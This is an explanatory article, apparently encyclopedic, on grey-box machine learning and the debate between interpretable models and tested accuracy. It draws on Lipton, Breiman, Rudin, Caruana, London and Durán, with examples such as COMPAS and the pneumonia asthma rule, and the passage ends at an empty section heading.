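# Grey-box machine learning: between interpretability and performance

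## What makes a model a white, grey or black box

Grey-box machine learning is the middle ground between models that a person can read in full and models that predict well but are too complicated for anyone to follow. A machine-learning model is a procedure for turning inputs into a prediction, which a computer works out from examples instead of a programmer writing it line by line. Lenders use such models to score loan applications, hospitals use them to estimate patients' risk, and chatbots run on them. Researchers disagree about how much explanation to expect for a model's predictions. Some hold that a decision with serious consequences calls for a model that people can read in full, while others would settle for thorough testing. The grey-box position is that total transparency of a complex model is neither achievable nor necessary, but that people can still make parts of it readable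 and judge the whole by whether it behaves sensibly.

### Five rules and a billion parameters

Building a model takes two steps. A person chooses its general form and leaves some numbers in it open; these numbers are the parameters. A computer then sets the parameters so that the model's outputs come as close as possible to the recorded answers in a collection of past cases. The control engineers Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, write the usual version of this fitting step as

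$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \left( y_t - \hat{y}_t(\theta) \right)^2$$

Here $y_t$ is the recorded answer in case $t$, $\hat{y}_t(\theta)$ is the model's output for that case when its parameters are $\theta$, and $N$ is the number of cases. Training searches for the parameters that give the smallest total squared error. A trained model is the chosen form with those values filled in.

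The result can be very small. Here is an invented one for a lender:

1. If the applicant missed a loan payment in the past year, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if debts exceed half of yearly income, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has held the same job for two years, approve.
4. Otherwise, if savings would cover six monthly repayments, approve.
5. Otherwise, refuse.

A clerk can apply this list in a minute, and a refused applicant can see which line was responsible.

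A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers coming in by its parameters, adds up the results and passes on a new number. Large language models have billions of parameters, and in the standard design they do roughly one multiplication per parameter for each word or piece of a word they produce. Someone doing one multiplication a second would need almost 32 years to get through a billion of them. Although that person could read every number, they would finish with the next word and still have no idea why the model produced it instead of another.

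A white box is a model whose whole calculation a person can read and follow, such as a rule list. A black box is a model whose calculation is too complex, or too secret, for a person to follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) counts both complex and secret models as black boxes. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, takes in more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula private. Publishing the formula would remove the secrecy, but publishing a network with a billion parameters would not make its calculation simple enough to follow. A grey box is a model that is partly readable and partly opaque, or one that people only partly understand.

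### Three senses of transparency

"Readable" can mean several things. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he distinguished three properties. A five-line list has all three, but a larger model may have only some of them.

Simulatability means that a person can take a whole model's input and parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, though the limits of human thinking restrict what it can mean. He also notes that a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, can be much larger than the path to any one prediction. A tree with four thousand end points may need only twelve questions for any one patient, so a nurse could easily trace that patient's prediction even though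 nobody could hold the whole tree in mind.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has a meaning that a person can understand separately. A standard example, which *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) also gives, is the generalized additive model (GAM). It adds up one curve per feature (a single input, such as age), so an analyst can draw each feature's effect on its own. A model is not decomposable if its inputs are obscure, for example because engineers have mixed and transformed the raw measurements. Lipton also warns that a part may look more meaningful than it is. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity.

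Algorithmic transparency is about understanding the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single best solution. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep networks, which have many layers. Their training methods worked, but nobody could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. Understanding the training doesn't ensure that people can read the resulting model, since even a provably optimal one can be far too big. Lipton adds that humans have none of the three properties.

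Researchers still use this scheme ten years later. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of readable models, sorts its candidates by Lipton's three senses and still describes interpretability as ill-defined. The benchmark limits the depth of ordinary decision trees to keep them simulatable, because decision trees are not always readable.

The same goes for linear models, which have the strongest reputation for clarity. With five features, a person can work out a prediction by hand. With 5,000 features, at ten seconds for each multiplication and addition, one prediction takes about fourteen hours. Each weight is still the amount the prediction changes when that feature rises by one unit, but a person can't understand a list of 5,000 weights in any ordinary sense, especially when many of the features rise and fall together. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists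 and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy version of any of them. *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia and de França, 2024) also describes the white, grey and black labels as sometimes subjective, and gives a linear model with many features as an example of a white box that can become less transparent.

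The label also depends on the reader. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no standard protocol exists for measuring simulatability or decomposability. It instead counted people's correct answers to multiple-choice questions, some about a formula's output and others about its behaviour as one variable changed. Scores on such a test depend on both the formula and the people tested. An engineer and a loan applicant would presumably score differently on the same formula, so calling a model a white box is incomplete without saying for whom and at what size.

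### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

The builders of an interpretable model restrict its form so that people can understand its calculation without a second model to explain it. They might allow only a handful of features, add up separate effects as a GAM does, or require that the predicted risk never falls as some feature rises.

A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for a black box's output after the model has produced it. For an image classifier, the explanation may be a saliency map, which highlights the pixels whose change would most affect the output. Another method fits a small linear model to the black box's behaviour near one case, and a third finds the past cases that the black box treats as most similar to it. Lipton points out that post-hoc explanations are attractive because they leave the original model unchanged, so it loses no accuracy.

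An explanation of a black box may be wrong. Researchers check it by measuring its fidelity, which is how often it matches the model's predictions. But as Rudin observes, an explanation can reproduce nearly all of a model's predictions while using different features. Suppose a lender's black box relies on income, and an explanation method produces a rule about postcodes. If rich and poor applicants live in different areas, the rule will match the black box on most applicants but give every one of them the wrong reason for the model's prediction.

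### Three meanings of "grey box"

Engineers traditionally call a model white, grey or black according to where it came from. In system identification, which builds mathematical models of physical systems from measurements of their behaviour, a white-box model is derived from physical laws, while a black-box model is a general-purpose mathematical form fitted to data. A grey-box model takes its form partly from theory and partly from data.

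Schoukens and Ljung describe a range of shades from white to black. In a snow-white model, the equations and all their constants come from physics. If the equations are known but a few constants are not, the engineer estimates those constants from data and the model becomes off-white, which is what many engineers mean by "grey box". Smoke-grey models rest on looser physical reasoning. Their example is an electric heater in a tank of water, with the voltage as input and the water temperature as output. A linear model from voltage to temperature will fail, because the temperature is driven by the heater's power, which is proportional to the square of the voltage. The engineer therefore feeds the squared voltage into a linear model and estimates the rest from data. Pit-black models contain no physics at all.

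A model can be white in this sense and still be hard to understand. In *An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models*, Boos, Mälzer and colleagues observe that as machine learning spread, the usual meaning of the colours shifted from the source of a model's knowledge to how well people can understand it, and that "grey box" now has no clear definition. They propose treating the two separately. Hooke's law, by which the force of a spring grows in proportion to its stretch, comes from theory and is simple, while a deep network comes from data and is complex. The finite element method, which cuts a structure into small pieces and solves physical equations for each, comes from theory but is hard to follow, so they call it "human-grey". A decision tree comes from data but is easy to follow, so it is "data-grey".

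Machine-learning researchers more often use "grey box" for a combination of readable and opaque parts. For example, the classifier of Vernon, Masuyama and Nojima (2024) uses a white box for easier inputs and a black box for harder ones. Other researchers, including Aldeia and de França, use the term for single models that fall somewhere between a white box and a black box.

The remaining meaning concerns how much people know about a model, whatever its design. Researchers can inspect every parameter of an openly published language model and record every number it computes. They have worked out what some of those numbers do, but most of the computation remains unexplained. Further research can bring such a model closer to a white box without changing the model itself. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a progress report on a research programme at DARPA, the US Defense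 Department's research agency, contains an early use that seems to fit this meaning. One contractor planned to experiment on a trained model "as a grey box" to build a readable causal model of it, though the report does not define the phrase.

These meanings are easy to confuse, and arguments about one do not apply to another. The water heater example shows that a little physics can make up for the weaknesses of a simple model, but it is not evidence that we can rely on a partial understanding of a language model.

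### Where the trade-off came from

Much of the interest in grey boxes rests on a belief that interpretable models predict less well. The classic statement of this belief is *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001), which divides statisticians into two cultures. Data modellers, 98% of statisticians by Breiman's estimate, assume that a particular kind of random process produced the data, estimate its parameters and draw conclusions from them. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown, look for any function that predicts well, and judge it by its accuracy on held-out data.

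Breiman objected that most statisticians drew conclusions about their model's mechanism rather than nature's. If the model imitates nature badly, a reader may clearly understand the model but not nature. The objection still applies to anyone who values readability for its own sake.

Breiman wrote that in prediction, accuracy and simplicity "are in conflict", and he graded models on both prediction and interpretability. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He had once shown a large tree about delays in criminal cases to an audience of Colorado judges, and overheard one say that it confirmed a suspicion about a slow district. Random forests, his preferred method, combine the votes of perhaps a hundred trees, each grown with some randomness. He gave them an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, since nobody can trace how a hundred trees arrived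 at a majority.

Breiman based the prediction grades in this report card on measured error rates and the interpretability grades on his own opinion. He compared single trees with forests on ten data sets, and forests had the lower error rate on all of them. The error fell from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising letters of the alphabet and from 5.9% to 2.9% on a breast cancer data set, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% for diabetes. The single tree was the only readable method in the comparison, so it does not show what the best readable model would have scored.

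Another observation in the same essay points the other way. Different models can have almost the same error, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear model, and many of the resulting models will typically have an error within 1% of the lowest but imply different conclusions about which variables matter. Researchers now use the term Rashomon set for all the models of a given kind whose error is within a small margin of the best one's. Breiman took the effect mainly as a reason to distrust conclusions drawn from any single model, and suggested averaging over many. But if the Rashomon set is large, it may include some simple models.

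The best-known chart of this belief appeared in 2016. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals dated 10 August, asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability: the best-performing methods, such as deep learning, were often the least explainable, and the most explainable, such as decision trees, were less accurate. It offered no data for this. The next day, the programme's manager showed prospective bidders the chart in his slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016). It plotted familiar families of methods with "Prediction Accuracy" on the vertical axis and "Explainability" on the horizontal axis.

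The chart's axes had no units or scale, the accuracies did not come from any data set, and DARPA marked explainability as "notional" on the slide. Rudin, who disputes that any general trade-off exists, also objected that the figure was not generated from data. DARPA could not have measured the horizontal axis at the time, since its own call for proposals described measuring the effectiveness of explanations as "a research challenge in its own right". The chart is easier to defend as a funding pitch. It introduced a "new approach", a set of techniques that would make models more explainable while keeping their performance high, and a sketch of the supposed starting point was enough for that purpose.

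Turning the sketch into a finding would require running all the methods on the same problems and deciding which of Lipton's senses the horizontal axis stood for. A linear model with thousands of features, for example, would sit at the high end for algorithmic transparency but near the low end for simulatability. DARPA kept the sketch, but by the 2017 update had relabelled the vertical axis "Learning Performance". In July 2021, Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* included a version of the chart, with the methods labelled "circa 2016" and the trade-off still labelled "notional".

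## The view that high-stakes decisions need interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known defender of white boxes. She holds that when a model helps to decide who stays in prison, gets a loan or receives treatment, its builders should make it interpretable from the start, because explaining a black box afterwards is too unreliable. She argues that for most such decisions an interpretable model can predict about as well as a black box, so the black box adds risk for no benefit. She has suggested banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version of the rule would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable methods were. Rudin accepts that some field might need a black box, but after working on health care, criminal justice,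 energy and credit, she had not found such a field.

### What 90% fidelity means

Her argument against post-hoc explanations begins with a dilemma. If an explanation matched the black box completely, the lender could use the explanation instead. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong in at least some cases.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and an explanation of the black box has 90% fidelity. The explanation matches the black box's decision for 900 applicants and contradicts it for the other 100. One of those 100 could receive a refusal with an explanation that implies she should have got the loan.

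The errors may also fall on the people who most need the explanation. If the black box approves 900 of the 1,000 applicants, the explanation "it approves everybody" has 90% fidelity but is wrong for all 100 applicants who were refused.

A lender can run both models, find the 100 mismatches and withhold those explanations. In the other 900 cases, the explanation may still give the right answer for the wrong reason, like the postcode rule that stands in for income. Comparing outputs can't reveal this, and an applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs the real reason.

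### The wrong answer to question 19

Opaque models can also hide mistakes in their inputs. Rudin's main example is a parole case that Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes in detail. Glenn Rodríguez had been in a New York prison for 26 years, since the age of sixteen, and had no disciplinary infractions in the last ten years. In July 2016 the parole board turned him down, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. An official had ticked "yes" on question 19 of the form, about whether the prisoner appears to have "notable disciplinary issues".

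Rodríguez could see the wrong answer, but the weights were a trade secret, so he couldn't show that it affected his score. He compared results with other prisoners and found one whose score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale when an official changed his answer to question 19 from "yes" to "no". Rodríguez's own score did not change. He returned to the board with the same score in January 2017 and, according to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), won parole and left prison in May.

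Rudin generalises from such cases with a calculation. If the people filling in the COMPAS form get each of its 130-odd factors wrong 1% of the time, independently, the chance of an error-free form is $0.99^{130}$, or about 27%, so about 73% of forms would contain a mistake. For a model with three inputs, about 3% would.

The parole case is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. Rudin herself notes that COMPAS would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. If the owner had published even a very complicated formula, Rodríguez's lawyer could have run it once with each answer and shown the board the difference. Publishing a model does not prevent mistakes, however. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, mention a transparent scoring system in which an input error contributed to the release of someone who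 then committed a murder while on bail. They claim only that people find errors more easily in a simple model.

### Why an accurate simple model might exist

All of this would matter less if interpretable models predicted badly. Rudin's reason for thinking that they often don't is the Rashomon set, which she and her colleagues have turned from Breiman's observation into mathematics. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, the set is

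$$R(\varepsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \}$$

Here $L(f)$ is the loss of model $f$, for example the share of cases it gets wrong. The best model in the class is $f^*$, and $\varepsilon$ is the extra loss the analyst will tolerate. If the best model is wrong in 30% of cases and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong in at most 31%.

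The argument is that if this set is large, at least one of its members is probably simple. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, illustrate this with a lottery over 100,000 complex models, of which 1% are good. If 526 of them are picked at random and labelled simple, the chance that none of the 526 is good is only about 0.5%. If 0.1% of the models were good, the simple group would need 5,156 members for that chance to be about as low.

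Real simple models are not a random sample, as the paper concedes, so its main theorem uses two other assumptions. One is that every good complex model $f_2$ has a simple model $f_1$ within some distance $\delta$ of it. The other is that the loss is smooth, which means that it can change by at most $K$ times the distance between two models. Together they give

$$L(f_1) \le L(f_2) + K\delta$$

So if a complex model is inside the margin by at least $K\delta$, its simple neighbour is inside it too. A large Rashomon set can contain many good models that lie far apart, each with its own simple neighbour.

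The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that simple models lie close to all the good complex ones, and Semenova and colleagues admit that analysts will find most of its conditions hard to verify. "Simple" means only that the model comes from a smaller class, such as polynomials of lower degree, so the theorem does not guarantee that a judge or a nurse could understand it.

That leaves the question of why Rashomon sets should be large. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace it to noise, meaning that the recorded features don't settle the outcome. Two defendants with identical records may turn out differently because one of them finds a job. The argument runs as follows:

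1. Noise makes a model's measured loss more variable. If each recorded answer flips with probability $\rho$, a model with error $e$ will show an error of $e + \rho(1-2e)$. With 20% of answers flipped, a model with 10% error shows 26%, and the variance of its loss on a single case rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. With more variable losses, success on the training cases is a weaker guide to success on new ones.
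3. An analyst who checks models on held-out cases notices this and switches to a simpler class, which does better there.
4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models is close to the best one.

Semenova and colleagues proved the first step for several kinds of noise and supported the second with a mathematical bound. The third is a prediction about what sensible analysts do, and in a simulation the best depth for a decision tree shrank as noise increased. They proved the fourth for decision trees under certain assumptions and saw the same pattern across 19 data sets. They also proved a direct link from noise to a larger fraction of good models, but only for ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large weights) with noise in the features. For noisy outcomes in general, they say, the evidence for the link is mostly experimental.

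Noise helps simple models only relative to complex ones, by blurring the fine detail that a complex model could otherwise exploit. The argument is therefore weak where there is little noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) makes an exception for outcomes that a complicated function determines exactly. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that neural networks dominate image recognition and language, where there is little noise because, for example, a picture of a chair is always a picture of a chair. Her claim that simple models do as well is about noisy tabular data, the kind used for most predictions about what a person will do or what will happen to them.

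Analysts usually can't measure the Rashomon set of a large model class, but they can train several very different kinds of model, such as a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression (a linear model for probabilities), and compare their performance. If they all perform about equally well, the set is probably large and searching for a simple model is worthwhile. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) credits this rule of thumb to Semenova and colleagues.

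Rudin came to this view through a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, using records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But power engineers could understand the logistic regression model, and their comments helped her team correct the data and redefine the problem, which improved the predictions more than any change of method had. A comparison of methods on a fixed data set would not show this benefit.

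### Three rules for predicting rearrest

A simple model may exist and still be very hard to find. The number of possible rule lists grows exponentially with the number of conditions, and older methods added one rule at a time without knowing whether a better list existed. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, solved this with an algorithm called CORELS. It looks for the list that minimises

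$$\text{share of training cases wrong} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, for instance, a further rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS builds lists rule by rule. For each unfinished list, it calculates the lowest score that any completion could reach. If that score is worse than the best list's score so far, it discards the unfinished list and all its completions. When no lists remain to examine, the best list found is provably optimal.

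From records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced this list for predicting arrest within two years:

1. If the person is aged 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On held-out cases, rule lists of this kind were right 66.5% of the time on average, against 66.0% for COMPAS. The difference is five correct predictions per 1,000 defendants, too few to matter. COMPAS is not a very demanding benchmark, since experts designed it by hand. A comparison with random forests is more telling, and Angelino and colleagues found their lists just as accurate on the same data.

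Anyone who reads the list can see what is open to dispute. It predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man, including one with no record, and it treats a woman of the same age differently. A court may well find that unacceptable, but it can debate the question without hiring an expert. The proof of optimality covers only the training data and the conditions CORELS could choose from, so it doesn't show whether the rules are fair or would work in another county.

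### Adding up curves

Rule lists make abrupt distinctions, so that a birthday can change the prediction. A GAM allows gradual ones. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, its formula is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and $f_1$ to $f_k$ are the features' curves. To make a prediction, a reader finds the person's value on each curve and adds up the heights. A height of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds and a height of −0.7 roughly halves them. In a linear model every curve is a straight line, which Rudin thinks is never right for age in medicine or criminal justice.

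An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that learns its curves from thousands of tiny decision trees. All the curves start flat. The algorithm takes one feature, fits a small tree to the remaining errors, adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve, and moves on to the next feature. It cycles through the features many times so that it doesn't give one feature all the credit just because it came first. At the end, it adds each feature's trees together into one stepped curve, which can be read without looking at the trees. EBMs can also include a few terms for pairs of features, which a reader can view as coloured grids. Rich Caruana, a Microsoft researcher who helped to develop these models, reports in *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare* that GAMs with pairs are often as accurate as unrestricted models.

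COMPAS itself may contain a curve of this kind. Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct it by plotting defendants' raw scores against their ages and tracing the lowest score at each age, assuming that nothing else had added to these people's scores. In their curve for general reoffending, each year of age lowers the raw score by 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after 50. Ageing from 20 to 30 therefore lowers the score by 0.56, while ageing from 55 to 65 lowers it by only 0.21.

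The bend matters because the news organisation ProPublica had assumed a straight line for age when it concluded that COMPAS gave Black defendants higher scores than white defendants with similar histories. If the real curve bends and the two groups differ in age, a straight-line analysis can mistake an effect of age for an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues conclude that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race, which is weaker than showing that it doesn't. Their curve is a conjecture, and it contradicts a formula in the company's documentation. The company disputed their reading of that formula. In a rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin and colleagues asked whether the formula left out some proprietary transformation of age, a question outsiders can't settle without the model.

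### The asthma rule

The most famous argument for readable models comes from a medical project of the mid-1990s on which Caruana worked. The aim was to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks did best. Verma and Gill (2021), summarising the project, give an AUC of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen one who survived.)

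Another team on the project trained a rule-based model on the same problem, and it learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real because asthmatics with pneumonia received such quick and aggressive treatment that they died less often than other patients, as Caruana explains in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk for AAAS. If a hospital had sent them home as low-risk cases, they would have lost the treatment that kept them alive.

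Nobody could read the neural network to see whether it had learned this rule. Caruana (2017) reasoned that it probably had, because the rule-based model had. The researchers might have found a way to correct the network for asthma, but Caruana worried that it could contain other bad patterns that the rule-based model had not revealed. The team judged the network too risky for patients and chose the less accurate logistic regression, in which they could adjust the weight for asthma by hand.

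A later EBM confirmed the worry about other patterns. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) lists heart disease, chest pain and an obstructed airway among the conditions that appeared to lower the risk. The age curve had suspicious jumps at round numbers, which Caruana attributes to human habits and policies, and it needed correcting above age 100 so that risk would not fall with age.

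The philosopher Alex John London, who thinks that tested accuracy should generally count for more than explanation, draws a different lesson. In London's view, the model was not wrong about what it was built to predict, which was death among patients who received the usual care. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who should receive that care. London concludes that models, whether readable or opaque, should be used only for the purposes for which they have been validated.

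London is right about the cause, and Caruana nearly agrees in his slides, where he calls the unrepaired EBM a good model for health insurers that needs changes before doctors use it to choose treatments. But even people who know that a model must suit its purpose can fail to notice when it doesn't. Ordinary testing on held-out patients would not have revealed the problem, because the asthmatics among them had received the same intensive care. A trial of the admission policy could have revealed it, but would have put patients in some danger, while reading the rule was quicker and hurt nobody.

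Reading the model exposed the error, though, because doctors know that asthma is dangerous. A false pattern involving an obscure blood test might have looked reasonable. The case therefore supports reading a model before using it, but not as a substitute for a trial.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

The Rashomon argument can also count against Rudin. If many models are about equally accurate, many of them may be readable, and their explanations may differ. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several algorithms for training GAMs and found that they could produce contradictory curves with equal accuracy. GAMs that used only a few features could also miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups unfairly, which weakens the case for short models. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) used 92 GAM visualizations and observed that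 researchers had barely studied which of the good models to show people.

If a lender's low-income applicants mostly have high debts as well, one GAM may have a steep curve for income and a nearly flat one for debt, while another has the reverse. The lender would tell a refused applicant to earn more if it used the first model, and to pay off her debts if it used the second. Each explanation would be perfectly faithful to its model, but neither would show what makes people default. The applicant might also have got the loan if the lender had happened to pick the other model.

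Rudin regards the variety as an advantage, since experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. That is a fair answer in the asthma case, where doctors have good grounds for preferring one curve to another, but less so if experts pick the model that confirms what they already believe. Black boxes have the same problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. People can at least compare readable models side by side, and for small decision trees researchers can now compute the whole set, most recently in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026).

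### Features that already mean something

Rudin limits her claim about accuracy to structured data with meaningful features, such as age and number of prior offences. A photograph, by contrast, consists of millions of pixels, and a rule about the brightness of one pixel would be short but useless. Before a rule can be useful, a person or an algorithm must turn the pixels into features that people can name.

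For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. To classify a bird, it finds a patch that resembles the head of a known sparrow, another that resembles a sparrow's throat, and so on, and adds up the similarities. The network uses these comparisons to make its classification, so they are not post-hoc, and she reports accuracy close to that of the original black boxes. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) extends the approach by finding many near-optimal networks of this type, so users can choose among them. But a deep network still computes the similarities, so a user can see that the model matched two patches without knowing whether the match was based on the feathers, the colour or the lighting.

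For text, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes models with a library of concepts that the designers fix before training. Each model has to express its output through those concepts, so different training runs at least share a vocabulary. The parameters still vary from run to run, and seeing how much each concept contributed does not show how the network detected it. By the definitions used for tabular models, both designs are grey boxes, because the last step is readable but the one before it is opaque.

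Even in tabular data, a clearly named feature can hide a judgement. Question 19 on Rodríguez's form was in plain English, but it asked for an official's opinion of him. A published three-line rule that used the answer would have been a white box, but its input would still have been wrong.

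## The view that tested accuracy is enough

A rival view holds that people should judge a model by how well it does in careful tests, whether or not anyone can read it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on medical AI and found no consensus, or trend towards one, on whether it needs to be explainable. The leading figure among those who say it doesn't is Alex John London, the philosopher who blamed the asthma error on using a model for an untested purpose. His 2019 argument is mostly about medicine.

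### Aspirin, lithium and mastectomy

London thinks that expecting experts to explain their decisions is a poor standard for medicine, where knowledge of causes is patchy. A structural engineer can say why a bridge will stand and which changes would weaken it, because engineers know nearly all the causes that matter. Doctors, by contrast, prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though how it works is still uncertain. Their everyday judgement can be just as opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an older patient, or for one with a second disease, often goes beyond what any trial has shown, and may not be able to say exactly what she based the decision on.

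A convincing theory can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another study, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because those who took the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than the others. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, a good test is a better reason for trust than a good explanation.

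These cases show that a theory can't replace a trial, but an explanation could still be useful alongside one, and Rudin would test her readable models too. London's argument therefore requires two further steps.

One argument for relying on tested accuracy is that reading a model reveals less than it seems to. Models learn associations, which need not be causes. In one model, a negative cocaine test in a patient's record raised the predicted risk of readmission to hospital. Knowing this doesn't tell a doctor what the test result indicates or how to keep the patient well. London worries that people who can read a model will mistake its associations for causes and act on them.

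The other step in the argument is that lower accuracy does definite harm. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer. If a black box finds 95 of the cancers and a readable model finds 90, choosing the readable model means missing five more. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". It is a prejudice because people who hold it choose a model before looking at the evidence, and it is lethal because some of the patients whose cancers are missed will die.

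London makes this charge only where nobody has shown that other benefits to patients make up for the risk. He doesn't object to a simple model that predicts equally well, so he and Rudin could often choose the same one. They disagree about who has to produce the evidence. Rudin wants supporters of a black box to show that no readable model is as accurate, while London wants supporters of a less accurate model to show that patients gain from it.

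London would require more than a high score on held-out data. He would limit each model to the tasks it was tested for, much as regulators approve drugs for particular conditions, and would require a trial that compared it with usual care and measured what happened to patients. Hospitals would keep auditing the model afterwards.

### What makes an opaque process trustworthy

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) propose a more general theory of when to trust an opaque process, which they call computational reliabilism. They were writing about computer simulations, which carry out far too many steps for anyone to check. If believing a result required checking every step, nobody would be justified in believing a simulated weather forecast. They propose instead that a person's belief in a result is justified if they hold it because a reliable simulation produced that result.

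It adapts the work of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who uses the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next cup will probably be good too, which is not the case when a bad machine makes a good cup by luck. The owner can benefit from a reliable machine without knowing how it works, but she needs some reason to think it is reliable. Durán and Formanek name four sources of such reasons.

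The strongest is verification and validation. Verification checks that a program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve. Validation checks whether the results match measurements of the world closely enough for the intended use. A program that perfectly solves the wrong equations would pass verification but fail validation.

Robustness analysis means checking whether models built in different ways agree. Ajelli and colleagues simulated a flu epidemic in Italy twice, once by following individual people and once by treating each area as a well-mixed population connected to others by travel. The two simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. In the second, 5% to 10% more of the population fell ill, because it left out the details of who meets whom. A health ministry would therefore have more reason to trust the predicted peak date than the predicted number of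 patients.

A third source is the record of successes and failures of the techniques that went into the simulation. The last is expert knowledge, since experts choose the assumptions and judge whether the results fall within a believable range. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic. They also require reasons to think each source is reliable, and admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

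Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine. If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable by these standards, they argue, doctors are justified in believing that its doses are right. They also object to the demand for transparency. An explanation of a black box comes from a second algorithm, and if that algorithm is opaque too, the doctor has no more reason to trust it than the first. This is a good argument against many post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a five-line rule list, which needs no second algorithm to explain it.

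Durán and Jongsma distinguish believing a prediction from acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby is at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both doctors believe the prediction and are putting safety first.

This kind of choice may be hidden inside an algorithm that recommends a treatment. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a black box that recommends chemotherapy. The recommendation may depend on a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, which neither the patient nor the doctor can find out. Durán and Jongsma's remedy is to have the system rank several suitable treatments, with information about risks and side effects, so that the patient can choose. That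 would restore the choice, although the ranking could still depend on values that nobody can see.

### Criminal faces

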